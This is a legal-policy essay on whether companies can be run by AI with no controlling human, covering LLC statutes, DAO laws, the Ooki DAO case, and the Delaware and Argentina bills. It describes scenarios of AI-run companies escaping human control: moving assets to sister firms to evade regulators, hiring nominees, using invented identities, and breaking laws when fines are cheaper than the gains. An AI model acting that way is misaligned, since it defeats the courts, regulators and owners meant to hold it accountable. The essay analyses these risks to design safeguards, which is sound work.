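1. An LLC is a legal person.
2. Its operating agreement, the private contract that sets its internal rules, may tie the company's acts to a program's output.
3. Its members may leave.
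4. The LLC may continue to exist after the last member has left.

If all four are true, the LLC has no member or manager who could overrule the program, although outsiders can still sue the company and the state can still regulate it. The program can be simple, as in Bayern's example of a network of vending machines whose software pays people to install and restock them.

Nobody disputes that an LLC is a legal person, but there is more doubt about whether its operating agreement can hand every decision to software. Bayern considers an objection suggested by the work of another law professor, Lauren Scholz, that such an agreement may be too indefinite to enforce. He answers that courts enforce much vaguer contracts. A 2018 Vermont law lets certain LLCs arrange their governance wholly or partly through blockchain technology, but an LLC that governs its members by software still has members.

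It is also odd for a contract to outlive everyone who made it. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that a number of states have enacted, partly addresses this by binding the company itself to its operating agreement. It is less clear who would enforce the agreement against the company once it had no members.

Members can usually leave. Under the uniform act they can leave at any time, although they may owe compensation if they do so wrongfully. In Delaware they generally cannot resign before the company winds up unless the agreement allows it, but a founder can write that permission into the agreement. A member's death is less likely to leave a company without members. Under *Nevada Revised Statutes § 86.491*, as reproduced by FindLaw, when a sole member dies, their status may pass to their heirs without anyone's consent, unless the company's documents provide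 otherwise.

### What happens after the last member leaves

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because LLC statutes generally dissolve a company that has no members.

| Law | If an LLC has no members | What its operating agreement can change |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform act | It dissolves after 90 consecutive days | Probably the whole rule |
| New York | It dissolves unless the last member's representative agrees within 180 days to continue it | The length of the period |
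| Delaware | It dissolves unless a replacement becomes a member within 90 days | The length of the period |

Bayern argues that the uniform act's 90-day rule is a default that applies unless the operating agreement replaces it. The act lists the rules that an agreement cannot change, and this rule is not on the list. The drafters' comment on the 2013 version supports him, since it describes every ground for dissolution in that section as a default except dissolution by a court or the state.

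Bayern's argument is weaker in New York. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) relies on the statute's words "or such other period", which let the agreement set a different time limit. An agreement could in theory set a limit of several centuries. But the time limit exists so that somebody can take over the company, and a court could reasonably refuse to apply it to an agreement under which nobody ever would. The same objection applies in Delaware.

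Bayern's clearest example of a law allowing memberless companies is Virginia's LLC statute, which lets an LLC form with no members. He also finds that the statute sets no default time limit for replacing the last member. Lawyers use laws that allow formation without members to create shelf companies. The 2006 version of the uniform act also allowed shelf companies, but the formation papers lapsed unless an organizer reported within 90 days that the company had a member. Under the 2013 version, an LLC does not form until it has a member. These rules suggest that the drafters accepted a company without members as a temporary state.

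A dissolved company still exists while someone collects its assets and pays its debts. Bayern points out that this can take years and that the person doing it need not be a member. However, the uniform act gives the task first to the last member's legal representative, and in some cases a court can appoint someone. Dissolution would therefore tend to bring a human back into the company, and the company's only remaining business would be to close down.

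### Two companies that own each other

Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, describes a variant in which two LLCs are each other's only member. Each LLC has a member, so the 90-day rule never applies. Corporation statutes usually stop a company from voting shares in its parent, but LLC statutes generally have no such rule.

Bayern's variant has a stronger basis in the wording of the statutes than the memberless LLC, because it does not depend on changing a default rule. It resembles Knobel's example of John, whose two companies owned each other, except that John still ran the bank accounts and signed the contracts, and no human does either in Bayern's variant. A court would have to decide whether a company with nobody in it satisfies the requirement to have a member.

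A company can also have human members who cannot control it. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members scattered around the world, 990 of whom would have to agree before anything could change. A full list of members would be little help to someone checking such a company. They would learn more by finding out who can change the operating agreement or switch off the program, and how many of those people have to agree.

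Rhee's *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* gives the usual view, that a corporation's managers must be natural persons, while other kinds of firm may have legal persons as managers. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, disagrees about Delaware. The state requires directors to be human, but its statute also lets a corporation's certificate of incorporation provide for management without a board. LoPucki tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate replaced the board with an LLC, and Delaware accepted the filing.

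That is weak evidence that the arrangement is valid, because the filing office does not decide such questions. The wording of the statute is better support. It gives the board's powers to whatever "person or persons" the certificate names, and in Delaware's statutes a person is not necessarily human.

The answer is clearer in the United Kingdom, where a company must have at least one human director. The government can direct a company without one to make an appointment, and ignoring the direction is an offence. A company left to software would therefore be breaking the law, although it would still exist. A UK limited liability partnership needs two members, but neither has to be human because both can be companies. German law discourages such arrangements through liability. LoPucki cites a rule that shareholders of a GmbH must compensate it for resulting losses if they deliberately or through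 gross negligence let someone who is barred from being a director run it.

### Why LoPucki thinks a ban would fail

LoPucki accepts that companies without humans are possible and considers them dangerous. A program could extort a ransom in bitcoin without a company, but it would need an identity to lease an office, sue a debtor or open a bank account easily. A company would give it a lawful identity that businesses are used to dealing with, while using a false human identity is a crime and may be discovered.

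Bayern saw few drawbacks, because a program can already do all this with the help of one willing human. His later book, *Autonomous Organizations*, argues that the idea is less frightening than it sounds. LoPucki replies that the human makes a difference, because even an unscrupulous one would refuse to do some things, can go to prison and cannot be quickly copied into other companies.

LoPucki has the stronger argument, and a point in Bayern's 2019 essay helps support it. Bayern explains that an LLC whose founder stays on gives a program little freedom, because the founder can rewrite the operating agreement or take the money. The founder could use those same powers to stop the program from doing harm. Partly for this reason, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would let AI systems run companies but still require identifiable human owners.

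LoPucki doubts that governments could prevent companies without humans, because they compete to sell company registrations. A company can form in one place and do business almost anywhere else, and courts elsewhere apply the law of the place of formation to its internal affairs. If 49 states banned companies without humans, founders could still form them in the fiftieth. By LoPucki's figures, fees and taxes from companies supplied 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004, so the state has good reason not to deter customers. Bayern relies on the same internal-affairs rule when he says that his argument needs to succeed in only one state.

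Events since 2018 have partly supported LoPucki. He quoted an estimate that a bill requiring companies to report their owners had a 1% chance of passing. Congress later passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, but the Treasury has since exempted every domestic company from it. The United Kingdom, however, introduced compulsory identity checks for directors despite the risk of losing registrations to other countries. Competition makes a ban harder to pass and easier to avoid, but LoPucki goes too far in calling such changes impossible.

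A state can also protect itself without changing another state's company law. It could refuse to license a company that has no human in charge, or require the company to have one before it hires staff or buys land there. These rules would govern business done in the state, not the company's internal affairs.

### Scherer's objections and Bayern's reply

The lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that statutes and courts would not allow Bayern's companies. He focused on the memberless LLC in blog posts from 2017 and in the article *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018). By Bayern's account, Scherer's main point is that New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. He also argues that the uniform act allows only members or managers to run an LLC, and that courts would reject the arrangement as absurd.

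Bayern replies in a 2019 essay that a definition cannot override a statute's operative provisions. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same law lets an LLC survive for a time without members. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so the two categories cover every LLC. Bayern concludes that this wording cannot exclude an LLC without members.

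Bayern also doubts that a court would find the idea absurd in a real dispute. Suppose an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out about the robot eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. Bayern asks what legal wrong the neighbours have suffered, and whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money. He adds that companies with a single owner once seemed improper too.

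*Salomon v Salomon* supports that last point, because the law then required seven members and the House of Lords accepted a company in which six of Salomon's relatives held one share each. But Salomon was still running the business. The example of the house also gives Bayern only limited support. It shows why a court might not undo a completed purchase, but the court could uphold the purchase and still order the company to be wound up.

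Bayern is more convincing about the definitions, and Scherer about the purpose of the rules. The periods without members give heirs or buyers time to take over. Allowing a company that nobody will ever take over would go far beyond that purpose, and a judge could refuse to allow it on a reasonable reading of the statute.

No American court appears to have decided whether an agreement can remove the 90-day rule permanently, whether two otherwise empty LLCs can be each other's only member, or whether an operating agreement still binds a company after everyone who made it has left. A legislature could settle these questions first, and bills in Delaware and Argentina deal directly with companies run by AI.

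Federal tax rules are a more immediate obstacle. After the founder left, the company would have to report a new responsible party to the IRS, and it would have no human to name. It would have a similar problem opening a bank account, because the bank must also identify a human who controls the company. LoPucki suggests that hired agents could open the account. That might work if one of them actually managed the business, but then the company would have a human in it.

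Despite these rules, the LLC could still exist under state law, even if it could not complete its federal paperwork truthfully. It could also hold cryptocurrency without a bank, which is why Bayern's first article on the subject was about Bitcoin. A recent bank letter naming the human in control of an unfamiliar LLC is therefore better evidence of human control than a certificate from the state.

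### What Wyoming and the Marshall Islands require of DAOs

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that governs itself through programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Members usually vote with digital tokens, and the programs carry out the result. Despite the name, most DAOs depend on human voters.

Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs since 2021. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that the company's articles must identify it as a DAO. The law requires at least one member, but that member can be another company. The law originally allowed a program alone to manage a DAO. Under a 2022 amendment, the members manage it, either by themselves or together with the programs, and someone must be able to modify the programs.

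The Brooklyn clinic has explored whether an AI could be a DAO's managing member or hold a membership interest. An AI cannot do so in its own name, because a member must be a person. A company could be the member and let an AI decide how it votes, but that raises the same question about who is in the company. The only human Wyoming's rules clearly require is a contact for the DAO's registered agent, and that contact need not control anything.

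In 2024, Wyoming created a legal form for nonprofit groups called the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association. It must have at least 100 members, which makes it hard to set up as an empty shell, but the members do not all have to be human and the state does not check who they are.

The Marshall Islands, which has marketed itself to DAOs, passed its own law in 2022. A DAO there can also register as an LLC, and it needs a local representative. The main difference is that applicants must identify humans behind the DAO, including anyone with a large share of the votes (generally 25% or more), which is closer to the checks a bank makes. But if votes are spread among thousands of anonymous token holders, nobody may reach that threshold, and the human on file may be someone who only handled the application.

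Both places limit members' liability for the DAO's debts. That protection, which the members of Ooki DAO lacked, is the main reason for a DAO to register.

### What the court did with Ooki DAO

Ooki DAO controlled software that let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. A company called bZeroX built and ran the software until August 2021, when its two founders transferred control to the DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, alleged that they did this so that the law could not be enforced against the business. In September 2022 the company and its founders settled with the CFTC for $250,000, and on the same day the CFTC sued the DAO for offering illegal trading and failing to check its customers' identities.

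The DAO had never registered anywhere, so it had no registered agent to receive the lawsuit. The CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Cryptocurrency groups objected that a DAO was only a technology and that the CFTC should find and sue the individuals responsible. The federal judge in California told the CFTC to serve the two founders as well, since they held tokens, and then allowed the case to continue.

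He held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people who act together for a common purpose without forming a company. California law lets such a group be sued under its own name. The token holders had a shared purpose, used a common name and voted on how to run the business. Nobody appeared on the DAO's behalf, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website to shut down.

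Because the DAO lost by default, the final judgment is a weak precedent on points that nobody contested. The ruling that the DAO could be sued carries more weight, since the cryptocurrency groups had argued that it could not.

The court did not decide whether individual token holders would have to pay. In its settlement with the founders, the CFTC had taken the view that members of a for-profit association are personally liable for its debts, and that anyone who voted with their tokens was a member. One CFTC commissioner dissented, objecting that this could make people liable merely for voting.

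Private lawsuits have gone further on personal liability. In *Sarcuni v bZx DAO* (2023), users who had lost money in a hack sued the same DAO under its earlier name, along with some of its token holders. Another federal court in California let a negligence claim proceed, reasoning that the token holders could be partners in a general partnership. In *Samuels v Lido DAO* (2024), a third judge reached a similar conclusion about investment firms that had allegedly helped run a different DAO. Both rulings came at an early stage, when courts assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true.

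A general partnership can arise whenever two or more people carry on a business together for profit, even if they never meant to form one. Each partner is liable for all its debts. If the caterer and four friends ran their business through tokens and never registered it, a supplier with an unpaid bill for $50,000 could try to collect the whole amount from any of them it could identify.

This reasoning applies only if people are in business together. If a program had no members, voters or owners, there would be no partnership or association to sue. A claimant would have to find whoever launched the program, kept it running or received its money, and prove a legal claim against that person.

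## Deciding what human a company run by AI must have

When a program has no company or partners behind it, a claimant has to look for whoever launched it. Legislators could spare claimants that search by letting AI run registered companies and requiring each company to have a human. They would then have to decide what purpose that human should serve.

A human contact can be served with a lawsuit but may have no power to pay the company's debts or stop the software. An owner who puts in capital gives creditors something to claim. A director who can switch the software off can prevent harm, and a guarantor with unlimited liability has a strong reason to prevent it. The caterer does most of these jobs in her own company, but a statute can require one of them without the others.

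Legislators must also decide who checks the human's identity, and whether the rule covers every company that does business in the country or only those formed there. Blycha and colleagues observe that responsibility for a company's acts stays tied to identifiable humans, because the people who control a company can face consequences when it breaks the law. The 2026 proposals differ greatly in how far they would preserve that tie.

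### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create a new kind of legal person called an artificial intelligence company (AIC). The company's manager would have to be an AI agent, which would also be its legal agent. The draft counts an AI agent as a "person" for that role only. The company, not the AI, would own the property and owe the debts.

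Each AIC has exactly one owner, called the member, which can be an individual or a Delaware corporation, LLC, limited partnership or statutory trust, but not another AIC. An AIC dissolves if it loses its member, and its operating agreement cannot change this, which rules out the kind of memberless company that Bayern describes. The member must also name a member representative, a human who acts on the member's behalf.

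| Role | Must it be a human? | Liable for the AIC's debts? |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | No, it must be an AI agent | No |
| Member | No | Only in certain cases |
| Member representative | Yes | Not because of the role |
| Officer at the registered agent's office | Yes | Not because of the role |

At first, Delaware would allow AICs only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials can exempt participants from some rules. Only an entity formed in Delaware can apply, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. Since the applicant becomes the AIC's member (its owner), no human could own an AIC directly during the trial.

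The registered agent must represent more than 50 other entities and keep an office in Delaware where an officer, director or managing agent is generally present during business hours. The agent who worked from a camper in Wyoming would not qualify. The registered agent holds the representative's name and contact details, and must follow any rules the secretary of state makes about verifying identities. Until those rules exist, it is unclear whether anyone would check who the representative is.

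An AIC in the trial may deal only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as entities. Read literally, this would let an AIC sell to the catering company but not to a passer-by, so it could not run a shop like Luna's. Before dealing with a customer, the AIC must disclose the member's name and contact details, the date the trial ends, and the fact that Delaware does not endorse it. It does not have to name the representative.

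### When the member would have to pay

Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, quotes the draft's principal author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, as comparing an AIC with any limited liability company, whose owners are not automatically liable for its debts. The draft goes somewhat further. If the AIC had enough capital when it acted, a claimant cannot hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or legal agent, which are common arguments for making an owner pay.

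To have enough capital, an AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have sufficient funds for its business. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, which the secretary of state would set, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets. If the minimum were $500,000, an AIC with $300,000 of liabilities would need more than $800,000 in assets, including at least $500,000 in cash or similar assets.

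Even if the AIC has enough capital, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", which is defined to include violations that the member should have recognised. The member is also liable if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. For example, if an AIC registered to sell ovens started trading cryptocurrency and its member ignored the reports, the member could have to pay.

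*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) summarises the member's liability for a general audience but leaves out this last exception. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the state's partnership with industry on AICs.

The draft seems to contradict itself on a more important point, whether the member must cover the AIC's losses. The member must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose an AIC with $1 million in assets and no other debts loses a $5 million lawsuit. If the minimum capital is $500,000, the member would have to add more than $4.5 million. But under another section, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is the member.

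A court might reconcile the two by limiting the duty to ordinary trading losses. Legislators would do better to settle the question themselves, because the answer determines whether an AIC limits its owner's losses at all.

### Whether a shell company could be the member

The draft's wording would allow a shell company to be the member. An LLC formed a week earlier could apply, and no clause expressly requires the application to name the LLC's owners. The draft also bans memberless AICs but does not extend that ban to a company that owns an AIC.

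The trial has some safeguards against this. The applicant must show that both it and the AIC have enough capital, name a human contact, and disclose any convictions and regulatory proceedings involving its key personnel. It must also swear that it can shut down the AI agent. The committee that approves applications includes the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, and it can ask for more information, including the owners' names.

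But no clause expressly requires the member to keep its own money after approval, and a member can meet a duty to add capital only with what it has. Suppose the catering company pays $60,000 for ovens to an AIC whose member is Larder Holdings LLC, and no ovens arrive. The caterer knows the member's name from the AIC's disclosure. She must sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery, because anyone who deals with an AIC in the trial after receiving the disclosures accepts that court. If the AIC has kept its minimum cash, it can probably pay a claim of this size.

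If the claim were for $6 million, she would have to seek payment from Larder Holdings. If that company had no assets either, she would need to find the people who controlled it and prove that they had done something wrong themselves. The AIC's disclosure does not name them, and the public certificate of formation may show only the lawyer who signed it.

The application file might name them, but she could not get it through a public records request because the draft makes records submitted to the trial's administrators confidential. Officials may share these records with other government agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries, but the list does not include private claimants. She could still ask the court to order Larder Holdings, the registered agent or the AIC's bank to produce their own records.

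An applicant has a good case for keeping its technical plans confidential, but a weaker one for hiding who owns it. Publishing the names of the humans who control each member would remove most of the difficulty and place little burden on honest applicants.

### What an AIC would be presumed to know

In *Quoine*, the Singapore court looked at what the programmer knew. The Delaware draft instead presumes that an AIC knows any fact that its AI agent possesses or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human could reasonably have foreseen.

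These presumptions would make fraud and mistake easier to litigate, because a claimant would not have to find a human who knew the relevant fact. But they may go too far, because a language model is trained on a large part of the internet. If an AIC bought a stolen oven and a report of the theft was in the model's training data, the company might have to prove that it did not know about the theft. The draft does not explain how the company could prove this.

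The presumption about knowledge covers the AI agent and the AIC but not the member, so it helps a claimant recover money from the company more than it helps anyone prove a case against a human.

### How far the Delaware draft has got

On 19 November, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that the proposal was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) says it cleared a legislative subcommittee, probably the one that worked on the trial for the state's AI Commission. One of its members, Representative Cyndie Romer, told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider the bill until 2027.

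The bill needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes fees and a tax of $1,000 a year on each AIC. Each company could test its idea for up to 24 months, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on companies run by AI would fail, and that without a legal way to operate they would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Registering a company also gives victims something to sue. That is a good argument for registration, but it does not show how far the law should protect the owner from claims. The best reason to protect owners is that few companies would volunteer for a pilot scheme that exposed them to unlimited claims.

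Delaware also has a financial interest in the outcome, as LoPucki would have predicted. Companies legally based there contribute more than $2 billion to the state budget, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit".

### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to rewrite its 1972 companies law. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, the bill would let a company do business through algorithms or AI agents without any employees, provided its name included the word "Automated". A company with no employees can still have human directors and shareholders, as the caterer's company did before she hired her first cook.

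The bill also creates a type of company for DAOs, the most autonomous type in the bill. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites legal analyses that find two human roles in it. A human legal representative must act for the company whenever something needs a person's signature, and a human promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Human shareholders are optional.

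The promoter's liability appears to cover only the company's beginnings, much as English law holds a person liable for signing on behalf of a company that does not exist yet. A supplier with an unpaid bill three years later would probably get nothing from the promoter. The subtitle of Stanciuc's article, which refers to a human "on the hook for its debts", therefore suggests more protection than the rule she describes would provide.

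Marval adds that one single-member company could own another, which would allow long chains of ownership. Public registries also could not issue resolutions that restrict the law or add conditions to it. If the law does not require an automated company to name a human in control, registries might therefore have no power to require one.

The bill has moved slowly. In June, Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended it before a Senate committee. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reports that the governing party revived the committee debate on 11 August. The bill was still in committee around 19 August, and specialists were divided over it, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley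 de Sociedades* (2026). In December, Markovic still described the non-human corporation as a proposal by President Javier Milei.

A different bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, puts more emphasis on the humans involved. According to its summary, it would cover automated companies and DAOs, and provide for identification of their real owners, human responsibility and safeguards for third parties. It would also have companies registered within 24 hours, which would leave officials little time to check the owners of an unfamiliar company.

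### Whether a fine can deter a company run by AI

The main argument for requiring a human is that a human can go to prison. Markovic describes a December 2026 paper by Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. They argue that a company run by AI can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. A competitor run by humans must also consider the chance that somebody will be imprisoned.

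Suppose a company can make 10 million by breaking the law, with a 20% chance of a 30 million fine. The expected fine is 0.2 × 30 million = 6 million, so the offence still earns 4 million on average. The state would have to raise the chance of a fine to one in three, or the fine to 50 million, to remove the profit.

That assumes the company can pay. If it started with only 2 million in capital, the result depends on whether it still has the gain when it is fined.

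| What the company loses if caught | Average cost | Average profit left |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fine of 30 million | 6 million | 4 million |
| Its capital and the gain, 12 million | 2.4 million | 7.6 million |
| Its capital only, because it has paid the gain to its owner | 0.4 million | 9.6 million |

In the last row, a fine of 500 million would deter no more than one of 30 million, because the company could pay neither. Even if the authorities were certain to catch the company, the owner would gain 8 million unless a court could recover the money from the owner.

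Delaware's draft partly addresses this by forbidding payments to the member that would leave the AIC short of capital and requiring a member who knowingly receives one to return the excess. If the rule kept the whole gain in the company, the second row would apply, or the first row if the member also had to cover the full fine and could afford to. The offence would be profitable in both cases.

A shell company run by humans faces the same figures, but it has to persuade a human to break the law. Suppose its manager would get a bonus of 100,000 for doing so, and would give up 2 million to avoid prison. A 20% chance of prison is then as bad for the manager as losing 0.2 × 2 million = 400,000, so the manager does better to refuse, even though the company would profit.

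An owner who stands to receive the 9.6 million is harder to deter, because prison would have to seem as bad as losing 48 million. A manager who is only a figurehead is also harder to deter, because prosecutors usually have to prove what a defendant knew, and a figurehead may know very little. If they could prove knowledge in only one in ten of the cases they detected, the chance of prison would fall to 2% and its average cost to 40,000, which is less than the bonus.

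The risk of prison is therefore most useful when it falls on someone who knows what the company is doing and can stop it. The figures leave out conscience, which leads many people to refuse unlawful requests whatever their chance of being punished. Developers also train AI agents to refuse such requests, but the training is imperfect, and someone dealing with a company cannot easily check it.

### Dissolving the company

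*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) is mainly about AI systems that might one day count as natural persons, and it treats companies as less of a problem. It argues that every company run by AI already has an off-switch, because governments can dissolve the companies they create.

The threat of dissolution can deter a company that expects large future profits. If the company in the example expected to earn another 50 million from lawful business, a 20% chance of dissolution would cost it 10 million on average, as much as it stood to gain. The threat would hardly matter to a new company with nothing to lose. The software could also keep running under another company's name after the dissolution.

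Markovic recounts a hypothetical scenario from Hoel and Aguirre in which thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group challenges them in court, moves its assets to sister companies and forms new ones. The Marshall Islands does require applicants to identify some of the humans behind a DAO, but the scenario shows why dissolving companies one at a time may be too slow.

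### A human with real control

Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre would let a company form or do business in a state or country only if a human the authorities can identify truly controls it and answers for its conduct. Their rule would be stricter than Delaware's draft, which allows a representative with no power over the AI agent's decisions. It would also apply to ordinary companies run by software, which state bans on AI personhood do not affect.

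Most founders would have to do little to comply with the rule. The caterer, for example, already meets it because she owns her company and is its only director. The rule would mainly affect companies that have only other companies as directors or managers, and those that have handed their decisions to software.

Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. A regulator could make this harder by testing control, for instance by asking the named human to halt the AI agent's payments or change its instructions while an official watches. Someone who has to phone another person for the password is probably not in control. Limiting how many companies one person can answer for would also help, since nobody can supervise a thousand businesses.

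They also leave open how far one jurisdiction can restrict companies formed in another. Many US states already stop an out-of-state company from suing in their courts until it registers to do business there, and a state could ask for a responsible human as part of that registration. EU member states have less freedom. In *Inspire Art* (2003), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Netherlands could not apply its own minimum capital and director liability rules to an English company that did nearly all its business in the Netherlands. A member state that wanted a human in every company would probably need the whole EU to adopt the rule.

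Hoel and Aguirre suggest that new FATF standards could cut off bank access for companies without such a human. This would affect any company that needed a bank account, wherever it was registered. It would have less effect on a company that held only cryptocurrency and dealt with others that did the same.

Their other proposals would be harder to carry out. They want a national registry that gives each AI agent an identifier, like a licence plate, and links it to a human supervisor. That would be manageable for a catering company with one purchasing agent, but much harder for a business whose agents create temporary copies of themselves all day. They would also ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, because prosecutors might need to read it to establish what a company intended. Even readable records could run to millions of documents, so investigators would probably need AI to search them.

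### Knobel's minimum human

Knobel's rule that every company needs at least one accountable human is easier to check. In a 2025 ACAMS Today article, he proposes applying it to any business, at least until people can trust or deter AI agents. The accountable human would be liable if no other human was involved, or if the only other human had given the AI a remote and unrelated instruction, such as "create a business to make money".

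Because AI can now produce convincing videos and images of passports, he would suspend online company formation until officials can reliably tell which are genuine. Founders would have to appear in person, for example at a police station or a bank, to prove that they are human. Countries could also require the human to live in the country and have their presence confirmed by a licensed professional, who would risk losing their licence. The check would be repeated whenever the company changed hands, because an AI agent could otherwise buy a shelf company that a human had formed.

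An in-person check would make it much harder for an AI agent to form a company under an invented identity. Like the UK's identity checks, though, it would not show who runs the company. Knobel recognises that an AI agent could hire a nominee to attend, but replies that at least one human would then be involved, even if only nominally, and that making that person liable would give them a reason to ask what they were signing up for.

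Nominees would probably charge more as the risk rose, but some people would still accept the role. A residence requirement could increase demand for them. Singapore requires every company to have a director who ordinarily lives there, and firms supply such directors to foreign owners for a fee. The rule still gives a claimant someone within reach of the local courts, although a nominee with few assets can pay very little.

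Knobel expects little extra bureaucracy if the human lives in the country. A founder in Bristol could visit a bank on her lunch break, but one on a Scottish island might lose a day. Founders in the UK form roughly 800,000 companies a year, so an hour for each would total 800,000 hours. Nearly all of these founders are human, so people the rule is not meant to stop would spend most of that time.

Suspending online formation would also conflict with the EU directive that requires member states to offer it. A more proportionate rule might let founders form companies online if an earlier in-person check backs their electronic identity, and require the rest to attend in person. That would keep most of the benefit of suspension with a small part of the burden, as long as founders have not handed their electronic identity to an AI agent.

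### A certificate that leads to the owner

Arbel and colleagues accept companies run by AI and focus on how to prove which company acted. They imagine a homeowner who lets an AI assistant speed up an internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other AI systems, and one of them routes the connection through a defence contractor's network. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the programs no longer exist and nobody can trace the one that approved the change.

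Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. An action would legally count as the company's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI agents.

If the catering company were an A-corp, a van dealer could check the certificate on an order and trace the order to the company and then to the caterer. That would be better evidence than a login, but it would not prove that the caterer knew about the order, and someone with a stolen certificate could still deceive the dealer.

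The certificate also works better for contracts than for harms such as hacking, because a dealer can refuse an order that lacks one, but the victim of a hack has no chance to ask for it. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption would not be enough and consider making A-corps compulsory. One way to enforce that would be to require firms that rent out computing power to check who is behind each agent.

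An A-corp's owners could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. This is fair to an owner who took sensible precautions, but few owners can follow thousands of decisions a day. If courts looked only at what an owner could have done at the moment of the harm, the least attentive owners might escape liability most easily. Courts could avoid this by treating the decision to leave a risky agent unsupervised as a fault in itself.

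Arbel and colleagues agree that holding humans liable will not be enough, and want the law to influence the AI systems directly. An A-corp would own the money and computing power that its AI managers need to achieve their goals, so a fine would make those goals harder to reach. They predict that managers would therefore take care and share control only with AI systems that have the same goals, and that companies that chose badly would run out of money.

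This is a prediction about systems that do not exist yet. It is most plausible for an AI manager with long-term goals, because one with only a short task to finish may have no reason to keep the company solvent afterwards. An A-corp also cannot lose more than it has, so the figures for a company with 2 million in capital apply to it.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes placing AI systems in operating companies with narrow purposes, under holding companies that humans control. A pilot using EU limited companies is in development. The holding company's directors could close an operating company that caused trouble, so they would have more practical power than a mere contact. Brensing describes the holding company as providing "ultimate human liability", but a holding company is not a human and normally limits its own owners' liability. Unless those owners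 give guarantees or the law makes them pay, an injured customer could be left with a claim against another company with no assets.
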